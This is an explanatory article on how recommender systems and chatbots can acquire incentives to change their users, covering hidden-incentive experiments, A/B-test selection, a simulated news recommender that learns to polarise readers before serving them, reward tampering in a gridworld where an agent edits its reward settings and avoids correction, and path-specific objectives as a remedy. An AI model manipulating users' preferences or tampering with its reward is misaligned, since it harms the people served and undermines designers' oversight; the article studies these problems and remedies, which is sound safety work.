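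The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so its appearance alone is not evidence of a hidden incentive. To test whether the outer loop increased the drift, they ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, this outer loop replaced the learners whose predictions were least accurate with copies of the most accurate ones.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests moved further overall. The platform typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, learners with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it, perhaps because only a good predictor benefits from users who are easier to predict.

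The 60% figure deserves some caution. With ten article types and interests rescaled as the paper describes, the printed equations never give any article more than about a 24% chance of a click, so no predictor could be right 60% of the time. The code presumably differs from the equations somewhere. The results also depend on the settings: Krueger and colleagues say that the pattern holds as long as the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. (Other researchers later reran the simulation to test path-specific objectives.)

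Measuring the drift required a user baseline, so Krueger and colleagues compared each type's interests, and the mix of types, with their values at the first step. They could also start both versions of the platform with the same users and random seeds, whereas a real platform can't repeat a year with the same people.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which keeps a learner from benefiting later from its own influence. It needs several learners and an equal number of copies of the environment. Each learner makes one decision in one copy, receives its reward and moves to the next copy, while another learner takes its place. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares scores.

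In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2 in reward in the current round. But the extra reward of 1 in the next round now goes to whichever learner has taken its place. Cooperating therefore helps a competitor, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation.

Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

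Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the platform, didn't work in the simulation. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training, it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the drift. Without population-based training, it mainly interfered with learning. The copies start with identical users but diverge, so a learner that moves to another copy may need to make different predictions there. This is a serious limitation, since real groups of users diverge too.

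### Selection by A/B test

A developer who checks for incentives to change users therefore has to examine the loss function and everything that decides which system survives. On a commercial platform this includes A/B tests, in which the company gives random groups of users different versions of a system and compares the results. It also includes choosing among saved versions of a model, and retraining on data from people who have used earlier versions. Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion applies only if no other part of the set-up adapts, but these procedures are easy to leave out of a diagram.

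YouTube's recommender shows how much optimization can happen outside the loss. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-ranking model that trains on a reward computed from what people do within a session. Language-model agents propose changes to the model, including to the reward's definition, test the promising ones on live users, and then select changes by business metrics that take days or weeks to measure. In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward using only live results and raised the main metric for that part of the site by 0.21%.

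Someone who read only the session reward would miss the criterion used to decide what went into it. The ranking model is itself trained on cumulative reward, so this isn't a case of a myopic learner inside an outer loop that optimizes for the long term. Wang and colleagues report no measure of change in users, so there is no evidence that the selection changed anyone. Better matching of videos to existing tastes could easily account for gains this small.

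*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training reward came from annotators' preferences, but Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It then tested each new model on engagement for seven days. Seven of the eight models it deployed improved on the baseline, with gains of up to 19.4% in depth of engagement.

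A seven-day test can favour a model that changes people only if the gains from the change exceed the losses within the week. In the earlier toy example, the gains from converting a moderate reader took a little over 33 days to match the losses, so a feed that did this would lose the test. Retraining on changed users doesn't alter that result, because random assignment spreads those users over both groups. A two-month test could favour the same feed.

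A/B testing also gives weaker control over what a system learns than population-based training, which copies the learned behaviour itself many times in one training run. But selection is speeding up. Wang and colleagues say their agents produce roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, larger populations and more frequent selection made failures more common, although 100 experiments a week is still far less selection than comparing a thousand learners at every step.

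*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) provides some evidence that outside selection can change current language models. Its agents never learned what the market rewarded and received no feedback. When the market charged them for the amount of text they processed and produced, their accuracy collapsed, because agents with low costs tended to give poor answers. The experiment supports the mechanism but did not test influence on users.

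### Separating better answers from different users

Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, offers a way to see whether a model won or lost an A/B test because it changed what people ask. Write $\mu(M,\pi)$ for the success rate of model $M$ on a mix of requests $\pi$. If users of the old model $M_0$ send the mix $\pi_0$ and users of the new model $M_1$ send $\pi_1$, the difference between their success rates is

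$$\underbrace{\mu(M_1,\pi_0)-\mu(M_0,\pi_0)}_{\text{performance}}+\underbrace{\mu(M_1,\pi_1)-\mu(M_1,\pi_0)}_{\text{composition}}$$

In Li's invented example, both models succeed on 90% of routine writing requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's first drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to ask for something harder next. In the second round, eight in nine of its users make a difficult request, compared with one in nine of the old model's users. The new model's success rate in that round is therefore lower, at 72.2% compared with 83.3%, even though it is the better model. Its better answers raise its success rate by 4.4 percentage points relative to the old model's, but the harder requests lower it by 15.6.

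The same arithmetic can favour a model that steers people towards easy requests, for instance by suggesting simple follow-up tasks. Its success rate rises even if it doesn't get better at anything. A developer can spot this by calculating the two terms separately, if the categories of request are fine enough to distinguish easy ones from hard ones.

The calculation depends on $\pi_0$, the requests people send to the old model, so it still requires a user baseline. The old model has also helped shape this baseline. As Li points out, people may already have stopped asking for the things it did badly.

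## User tampering in a political news recommender

Krueger and colleagues rewarded their recommenders only for the next click. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) asked whether a news recommender also rewarded for later clicks would learn to change its readers' politics. They used a causal influence diagram to define what they call user tampering, and trained a small recommender on simulated readers to see whether it would learn to tamper.

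### Two readers with the same clicks

Evans and Kasirzadeh begin with an example of two students, Alice (not the Alice in the diet example) and Bob. Both have just joined a platform that recommended them the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked on all three. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for the two students, but if it now shows each of them an article about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click.

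In reinforcement learning, the state and the action together are supposed to determine the odds of what happens next. Here the two students have the same state and action but different odds, so something is missing from the state. Evans and Kasirzadeh add a hidden variable called the user state, $\theta^T_x$, for the reader's actual preferences, opinions and interests at step $x$. The recommender never observes it.

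The hidden variable, the reader's interests, needs two arrows. One runs from the reader's interests to the next record of clicks, because people click on what interests them. Developers could remove this arrow by leaving clicks out of the record, but then the system couldn't learn how its recommendations affect later clicks, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning. The other arrow runs from each recommendation to the reader's interests at the next step. Evans and Kasirzadeh claim that reading can change people, but they don't claim to know how.

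Together the arrows create a path from a recommendation to later reward:

$$A_x \rightarrow \theta^T_{x+1} \rightarrow S_{x+2} \rightarrow R_{x+1}$$

Today's recommendation $A_x$ changes the reader's interests tomorrow, which affect whether the reader clicks on tomorrow's recommendation. The record $S_{x+2}$ includes that click, which produces the reward $R_{x+1}$. The designers intended another path, $A_x \rightarrow S_{x+1} \rightarrow R_x$, in which the system shows an article and the reader clicks on it. Rewarding something other than clicks, such as time spent reading, doesn't remove the path through the reader's interests.

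### Learnable and exploited tampering

As in the simpler feed diagram, a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore define tampering using the concept of an instrumental goal, which they take from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. This is narrower than an instrumental control incentive, which can exist even when the best policy is to leave the user alone.

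User tampering is learnable for a recommender, by their first definition, if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the variables $\theta^T_t$. The definition doesn't mention harm. In one of their examples, a drinks company's advertisements show people drinking its product after a game of basketball. A recommender could learn to show someone posts about basketball, and then show him the advertisement once he takes an interest in the sport. This would be tampering even if he were glad to have discovered basketball.

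The second definition is about what the trained system does. A recommender exploits user tampering if and only if there is some state $s_t$ in which

$$\pi(s_t) \neq \pi'(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it learned and $\pi'$ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on readers' interests. Readers in that other world can still change their minds, but what the recommender shows them plays no part in it.

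The second definition compares two worlds rather than two states of the same user, so an investigator doesn't need to know what Bob thought in January or decide whether Bob in June is a better judge of his own interests. This is an advantage over before-and-after studies, but someone has to produce $\pi'$. In a simulation, they can do this by switching off one rule and training again. A company would need readers who click as people normally do but never change in response to what they read.

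It could try to build such readers by fitting a statistical model to past behaviour and removing the effect of recommendations on interests. But to remove that effect, it would have to separate the changes its recommendations caused from those that would have happened anyway, so the simulator would still need a user baseline.

Taken literally, the definition is also too sensitive, because a difference in a single state is enough. When Evans and Kasirzadeh retrained their recommender several times, its policy varied slightly, so two runs in the same world could fail the test. A recommender that held back an upsetting article because it might put someone off reading the news would also count as exploiting user tampering. A more useful test would train many recommenders in each world, check whether their policies differ more between worlds than within one, and then examine those differences.

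### A simulation with thirty posts

In the simulation, a recommender shows one reader 30 political posts in a row. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. Evans and Kasirzadeh invented five types of reader, each with a starting probability of clicking on posts from each kind of source. The recommender's input does not include the reader's type.

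The rule that makes tampering possible applies when a reader sees a post from the opposing side. The probability that he clicks on posts from his own side is then multiplied by a polarisation factor, drawn at random between 1.01 and 1.10 and averaging 1.055. For a left-wing reader who sees a right-wing post,

$$\theta^{L} \leftarrow \min(p\,\theta^{L},\ 0.75)$$

where $\theta^L$ is his probability of clicking on a left-wing post and $p$ is the factor. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the cap of 0.75 arbitrarily, because a reader who clicked on every post from his own side seemed unrealistic. The rule never applies to centrists.

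Under the rule, the recommender can get more clicks overall by showing people posts they don't want. Suppose a reader is strongly left-wing, with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and 0.1 on right-wing ones, and the recommender has this information from the start. Opening with a right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks on average. It also raises his chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to about 0.422, which adds about 0.64 clicks over the remaining 29 posts.

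The table gives the starting probabilities and two figures calculated from them, with the factor fixed at 1.055 and the reader's type known in advance. The first is the expected number of clicks from 30 posts, all from the reader's favourite source. The second is the highest expected number the recommender can get by showing opposing posts first.

| Reader | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post | Clicks, favourite source only | Clicks, opposing posts first |
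|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 (11 opposing posts) |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 11.6 (14 opposing posts) |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.0 | no gain possible |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 11.6 (14 opposing posts) |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 14.8 (11 opposing posts) |

Evans and Kasirzadeh trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. The state consists of six counts, the number of posts shown and the number clicked for each source, which allows about 1.9 million combinations. They chose this method because it provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a neural network might have learned a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. But the proof assumes that the state and the action determine the probabilities of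 what happens next. Alice and Bob show that a record of clicks doesn't do this, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply here.

### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Evans and Kasirzadeh ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each type of reader and plotted how often it chose each source at each step. With left-wing readers, it shows centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, and the clicks reveal what type of reader it has. In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing posts, which these readers rarely click on. For the rest of the episode, it shows mostly left-wing posts, which they now click on more often than they did at the start.

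The pattern is reversed for right-wing readers, so the recommender hasn't simply learned to push everyone to the left. Centrists, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect, go through no polarising phase, and the recommender shows them posts roughly in proportion to their initial preferences. The three phases also appeared with four types of reader absent from training: extremely left-wing, extremely right-wing, and left-wing and right-wing readers who dislike centrist posts. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, since the new readers follow the same polarisation rule.

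The tampering doesn't seem to have gained much reward. Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the learned policy with a crude one that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far, and the two earned similar rewards. A rough calculation for the strongly left-wing reader suggests why. If the learned policy spends eight posts on profiling (four left-wing and four centrist), seven on polarising and fifteen on left-wing posts, it gets about 11.4 clicks, compared with 10.8 without the polarising phase. The crude policy gets up to 11.7 if it correctly settles on left-wing posts after the first ten. Its random phase includes about three right-wing posts by chance, and these raise the reader's click probability from 0.40 to roughly 0.48.

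Evans and Kasirzadeh find this more worrying, because training consistently led to the polarising policy even though less manipulative ones earned about as much. But this also suggests that a platform with readers like these could drop the polarising phase and lose very few clicks. Developers wouldn't notice the polarising policy from click totals, so someone would have to stop the training process from finding it.

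The paper doesn't report training $\pi'$, the policy for a world without influence. It infers exploitation from the plots, mainly from the run of right-wing posts that left-wing readers rarely click on. This inference is reasonable, and the results for centrist readers support it. Still, the recommender has to find out which readers are centrists, and an imperfectly trained one might also show a run of unpopular posts because it was still testing the third source. Retraining with the polarisation factor set to 1 would separate the two explanations. If the run of opposing posts disappeared, that would show the recommender had been exploiting the polarisation rule.

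### Tampering with transitions

User tampering resembles an older worry about reinforcement learning, reward tampering, in which a system gets more reward by changing the process that computes it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds but have mistakenly set the reward function to reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

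In their introduction, Everitt and colleagues count it as a present-day case of reward tampering if social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes when the intended task was to provide useful content. Evans and Kasirzadeh disagree, because a recommender's reward function is a fixed formula that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and changing a reader doesn't change the formula. The reader is part of the environment, so changing the reader changes how the environment responds to the next recommendation. In reinforcement learning, the transition function determines these responses, so Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering a form of transition tampering.

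The distinction matters because of a fix called current-reward-function optimisation. The agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from changing its future reward function. In the grid, one version of this agent neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user, and gathers diamonds as intended. The fix makes no difference to a recommender, because its reward formula always gives one point per click. After seven right-wing posts, the strongly left-wing reader clicks on about 58% of left-wing posts instead of 40%, and the current formula gives full credit for the additional clicks.

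Evans and Kasirzadeh trace the failure to an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call privacy, which is that the reward function may affect the world only through the agent's own actions. In a recommender, the reader's interests would play the role of the reward function, and they affect the world directly because the reader chooses what to click. Removing that direct effect from the model would mean leaving readers' responses out of the state.

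Their reply doesn't fully cover the social media example, though. Everitt and colleagues also describe tampering with the reward function's input, where an agent leaves the formula alone but changes how its observations relate to what they are supposed to measure. If clicks are supposed to measure how useful an article is, a recommender that gets a reader to click on articles he finds useless fits that description fairly well. But some change is normal, and Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended. To apply this to readers, a platform would need a user baseline and a limit on how far the link between clicks and usefulness may drift from it.

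Most of the other fixes protect a sensitive variable from the agent in one of two ways. The agent can use the variable's current value when it evaluates the future, or the designers can replace the variable with one that the agent can't influence. One proposal of the second kind rewards the agent according to the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both methods can be applied to the reader instead of the reward function, but each then requires a user baseline. For the first, the baseline is a snapshot of the reader's present interests. For the second, it is an estimate of what those interests would have been under a reference policy. With either method, the platform can no longer reward the system for the clicks it actually gets.

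### Frozen interests and changes of mind

The snapshot, the frozen model from the redesigned feed, can't follow a user's own changes of mind. Someone who moves to a new city may start to care about its council elections without a recommender influencing her. If the model predates the move, the feed gets no extra reward for showing her local news, however often she clicks on it. Adapting to such changes is one of the main reasons to want a feed that learns.

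Updating the model regularly would help her, but the updates would also include changes that the recommender caused. If a feed took a new snapshot after every 30 posts, a strongly left-wing reader who had seen seven right-wing posts would enter the next snapshot with a click probability of 0.58. If the feed's horizon extends past the update, polarising him before the update increases its reward afterwards. The developers can prevent this by ending the horizon at each update, but the new snapshot still mixes changes that the feed caused by accident with changes that the reader would have made anyway. Keeping only the latter would require an estimate of how readers would change without the feed.

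Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. Platforms want to base the system's reward on what users visibly do, because they sell engagement. They also want the system to take account of later rewards, because that is the advantage of reinforcement learning. A system with both features can increase its reward by changing the reader's interests. Giving up either feature would prevent this, but Evans and Kasirzadeh don't expect commercial platforms to stop rewarding engagement.

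This argument treats the path as enough to make tampering learnable, but under the paper's own first definition it isn't. If all the simulated readers were centrists, the general diagram would look the same, but there would be no tampering to learn. The argument does show that the diagram can't rule out tampering for such a system. Whether tampering increases the system's reward depends on how people respond to posts.

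### Does the polarisation rule hold for people?

Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the polarisation effect into the simulation, so the experiment can't be evidence that the effect exists. They say they simplified the effect to test whether a recommender would use it if it existed. They support the idea with research including *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), which reports a field experiment.

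Later evidence is mixed. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month field experiment in which seeing news from the opposing side on Facebook reduced affective polarisation (hostility towards the other side). In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election. These users saw more from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

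The simulation's result is sensitive to this. For a reader whom the recommender already knows to be strongly left-wing, showing a first right-wing post increases clicks overall only if it raises his later click probability by more than about 2.6%. Evans and Kasirzadeh assumed 5.5% on average. Studies of polarisation don't provide that number, since someone can become more hostile to the other side without clicking more on posts from his own side. If opposing posts made readers more moderate instead, the recommender would get the most clicks by showing mostly posts from the reader's own side. It would show much the same posts if they had no influence on readers, so there would be little or no exploitation under the second definition.

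The simulated readers also stay for all 30 posts, even when a quarter of the posts come from a source they dislike, whereas a real reader might close the app. Their interests change only when they see opposing posts, so the starting probabilities are a perfect user baseline, which no platform has.

There is better evidence that real feeds can change political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, so a chronological feed may not restore the opinions people had before using the algorithmic feed. The experiment shows that the feed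 influenced users' opinions, but it doesn't show whether the change in opinion contributed to the increase in engagement, which user tampering would require.

Real platforms also don't usually rely on reinforcement learning alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement-learning components added to YouTube's larger recommender system changed watch time by less than one percent in live tests. In *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, a 2023 talk at Cambridge, Carroll asked whether recommendations are enough to manipulate users and whether real systems will act on the incentive to do so. The simulation does not answer either question, because Evans and Kasirzadeh set the strength of the influence themselves and involved no real people.

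## Path-specific objectives, which give no credit for changing the user

A feed has no incentive to polarise a reader if its reward excludes the clicks that result from polarisation. The feed rewarded for predicted clicks already works this way, because its reward comes from a fixed model of the reader's original opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this design to long sequences of decisions and to other things a system should not change, such as its own reward function. The method separates an action's effects on reward by causal path, and trains the system only on the effects that don't come from changing the user.

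### Delicate and stable states

Researchers usually try to make reinforcement learning safer by finding a better reward function. For a person's preferences, this would mean specifying which preferences people ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues instead aim to remove any incentive to control those preferences. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action).

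Political beliefs are subtle because there may be no defensible ranking of them, or because it would be wrong to build one into a machine. Developers may also doubt that they can describe what they want. In other cases they can describe it but can't enforce it, since a system that can rewrite its reward function can also delete the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a market price. Sometimes a decision is someone else's job, which is why we ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

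Farquhar and colleagues' method is only safe if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it when nothing is trying to influence it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable too, since most people can think for themselves while influences pull them in many directions.

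### Splitting an effect by its route

In the toy feed, the balanced post gets 0.5 clicks on average from a moderate reader. The slanted post gets 0.8 because it turns him into a partisan before he clicks. If his opinion stayed the same, it would get only 0.3. Switching to the slanted post therefore loses 0.2 clicks directly and gains 0.5 by changing his opinion.

The loss of 0.2 is a path-specific effect, a concept Judea Pearl defined in 2001. To calculate one, we choose a default action and decide which arrows in the diagram to count. Variables respond to the action the system is considering along the arrows we count, and respond along the others as if the system had taken the default action.

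Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram in which the world at each step $t$ consists of a delicate state $Z_t$ and a robust state $S_t$, which the system may influence freely. The system takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$. Under the path-specific objective, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\bar a$ is the default action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the way the delicate state would develop after the default action. The policy $\pi$ fixes what the system will do at later steps. The score is thus the reward that $a$ would earn if the delicate state developed as it would under the default. (Strictly, the path-specific effect also subtracts the reward for the default action, but this is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which one is best.) With the balanced post as the default, a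 moderate reader gets the balanced post, as he did from the feed with the frozen click predictor.

The objective provably removes the control incentive by leaving out, from the current step onwards, every arrow to the next delicate state from an action or a robust state. The arrows from robust states are left out too because a feed could otherwise change the reader's opinions indirectly, for instance by getting him to visit more often and so read more of everything. Without either set of arrows, no path leads from the action to any later delicate state, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on those states. The arrows still exist in the real world, but a system that is optimal for this objective is also optimal for the reduced diagram, so its incentives follow from that diagram.

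A path-specific objective can greatly reduce a platform's clicks. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* imagined a feed that suggests five posts in a row to a reader who leaves as soon as he doesn't click on one. He clicks on each cat post he sees with probability 0.5. He clicks on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but it makes him so fond of pandas that he clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a feed that maximises clicks shows pandas. The path-specific objective scores posts as if his taste had not changed, which gives the panda posts only about 0.66. The feed then shows cats and loses about half its clicks.

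### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. They consider a policy baseline the most principled, where the designers pick a policy they trust and simulate how the state would change under it. If the designers can't simulate the whole system, they can use a state baseline, which is a rule for how the state tends to change from one step to the next whatever the system does. The simplest option is to hold the state fixed at a recorded value, which works if the designers expect little change.

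Each of these is a reference that the designer chooses. The proof holds for all of them, because it needs only that the assumed development doesn't depend on the system's action. But the feed's behaviour does depend on the choice, as the toy numbers show for a moderate reader:

| Assumed development of the reader | Slanted post | Balanced post | Feed shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays moderate (fixed state, or a policy of balanced posts) | 0.30 | 0.50 | Balanced |
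| Becomes partisan with probability 0.3 (state baseline) | 0.45 | 0.50 | Balanced |
| Sees a post picked at random (policy baseline) | 0.55 | 0.50 | Slanted |
| Sees a slanted post (policy baseline) | 0.80 | 0.50 | Slanted |

In every row, the feed has no incentive to change the reader's opinion. In the last two rows it still converts him, because it treats him as if he would probably or certainly have become a partisan anyway. The feed switches to slanted posts once the assumed chance of conversion exceeds 40%. Farquhar and colleagues used random recommendation as a policy baseline in their own simulation, but it isn't neutral in this example, because half of all random posts convert a moderate.

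Developers need a user baseline to calculate the reward, even though the proof doesn't require one. They have to supply each reader's present state and a forecast of that state for every later step.

Several older designs are path-specific objectives with a particular reference. The frozen click predictor uses a fixed state as its reference, and so does current-reward-function optimisation, where the delicate state is the reward function. Another design uses a policy baseline, rewarding the agent according to the reward function the user would have chosen under a safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues also classify decoupled approval, which collects feedback on a different action from the one the system took, as a path-specific objective.

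Context swapping fits less well. The other copies of the platform stand in for a world the learner hasn't influenced, but they drift apart over time, and after a number of steps the learner returns to a copy it has already changed. Context swapping therefore weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these designs also need the delicate state to be stable, an assumption they say earlier work had not acknowledged.

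### Why an A/B test can't measure the objective

Experiments can in principle supply the numbers for a single step. A company that could observe opinions would measure how often moderates click on slanted posts and how many readers remain moderate after a balanced post, then combine the two. Over several steps, experiments alone are not enough, however large they are.

Suppose a funny post keeps a reader on the site for an hour, while the default post would have kept her for ten minutes. She clicks more during the longer visit, and the objective should count those clicks. She also reads more comments, which change her opinions, and the objective should ignore any clicks that result from that change. Computing the objective therefore requires knowing how often she would click if she stayed for an hour but held the opinions she would have after ten minutes. Test groups can't measure this directly,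 because no group can stay for both an hour and only ten minutes.

In general, experiments can't identify a path-specific effect if the action changes a variable that affects reward both along a path that counts and along one that doesn't. The robust state at the next step is usually such a variable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that calculating the effect requires combining outcomes from different counterfactual worlds, which experiments can't do without further assumptions.

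A simulator avoids this problem because it can run the same reader twice. The developers first run the default policy and record how the reader's opinions develop. Then they return to the starting point and run the candidate action with the same random draws, replacing her opinions at every step with the recorded ones. The reward in the second run is the action's score. This score is exact for the simulated reader, but it applies to real readers only if they change in the way the simulator assumes.

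A poor simulator can make the feed choose badly, as the random baseline did in the toy example, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change the user, because the recorded opinions still don't depend on the candidate action. The designers also have to draw the causal graph, observe at least part of the delicate state and decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues list all of these as difficulties and call the last a complicated ethical decision. As of 2026, there seems to be no published application of path-specific objectives to a commercial recommender or chat assistant.

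### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the objective on a small problem where an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

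The person's position is the delicate state. To judge the results, the researchers also calculated an "oracle" score, which subtracts 11 for barging. Designers could build that penalty into the reward in a case this simple, but the score stands for a judgement that they couldn't write down in a harder case.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
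| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent evaluates its actions as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, the short path always earns nothing, so the long one is best. The designers want the low reward because the reward function leaves out something they care about.

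The third agent barges by accident in about one run in twenty, judging by the difference between its two scores. Once the person is in the river, it takes the short path and collects the 10. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the agent adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause. The same behaviour is less attractive in a feed that keeps updating its snapshot of the reader, because the feed would go on serving slanted posts to someone it had converted by accident.

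The payoffs also show that the objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person into the river without giving it a reason to avoid doing so. When the agent assumes that the person hasn't moved, barging and then taking the long path scores 0 plus 1, the same as taking the long path immediately. Unless delay carries a small penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The news platform again

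Farquhar and colleagues then reran Krueger and colleagues' simulated news platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a platform shouldn't try to change what people like but may win their loyalty with good service. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

The researchers changed the score that population-based training uses to choose which recommenders to copy. In the fixed-state version, they calculated this score as if users still had their original interests. The policy baseline used the interests that users would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that users of each type came to like their favourite kind of article slightly more at every step.

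With all three versions, users' interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary population-based training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. More accurate recommenders cause more drift on this platform, so the objective could have reduced drift just by producing worse recommenders, but the similar accuracy makes this unlikely.

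Context swapping, which had made no significant difference in the original experiments, seemed to help at first because it slowed learning. But it also stopped recommenders from fitting one copy of the platform too closely, so they eventually became more accurate and caused more drift.

Even random recommendations caused some drift, since the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows each type of user the same kind of article more often. Removing the incentive to change users can't remove this part of the drift, which is a by-product of recommending accurately.

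Farquhar and colleagues measured drift as the distance from users' starting interests, so the evaluation needed a user baseline too. They gave no oracle score this time, because they didn't know how a recommender should treat people's preferences. The slower drift is therefore evidence that the objective affected which recommenders survived, but not that it left users better off.

Treating loyalty as robust is also questionable. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. But habits of use are part of the user state too, and a companion chatbot trained with the same division would keep its full incentive to make people come back.

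### Side effects without an incentive

The main objection to path-specific objectives is that many delicate states may not be stable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A feed that tries only to match his present interests will radicalise him even though it has no incentive to do so, and the objective gives it no incentive to stop.

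"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" compares the problem to the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring users to type a command before deleting their files protects against accidents but not intruders, whereas requiring a password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit things that accidents rarely damage but a determined attacker could damage.

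It is hard to know in advance whether a person's opinions belong in that category. One harmful example can prove that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues describe proving stability as an open challenge. Anything that can be manipulated is unstable under some behaviour, so stability is always a matter of degree and has to be established empirically.

Farquhar and colleagues think the assumption might be reasonable for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. If users' opinions shifted as a by-product of showing them engaging posts, political opinions are less stable than Farquhar and colleagues hoped.

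Carey defines a separate concept for such side effects, the impact incentive. It exists for a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c$$

where $W^{\pi}$ is the value of the variable under that policy, $W^{\pi'}$ is its value under a baseline policy, $\delta$ measures the distance between them and $c$ is a threshold. The definition doesn't ask whether the change helps to earn reward. Take the feed that earns predicted clicks, which converts a moderate reader by accident if he already clicks on 60% of slanted posts. Compared with a policy of balanced posts, it has an impact incentive. Compared with a policy of slanted posts, it has none, because he would have become a partisan either way.

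A diagram permits an impact incentive on a variable whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision, even if no path to the reward runs through the variable. Cutting the path from opinions to reward, as a path-specific objective does, therefore doesn't rule out an impact on opinions. The diagram alone could rule one out only if the feed couldn't affect its readers' opinions at all. To find out whether a particular feed has this impact, an investigator needs a reference policy and an estimate of the user's state under that policy.

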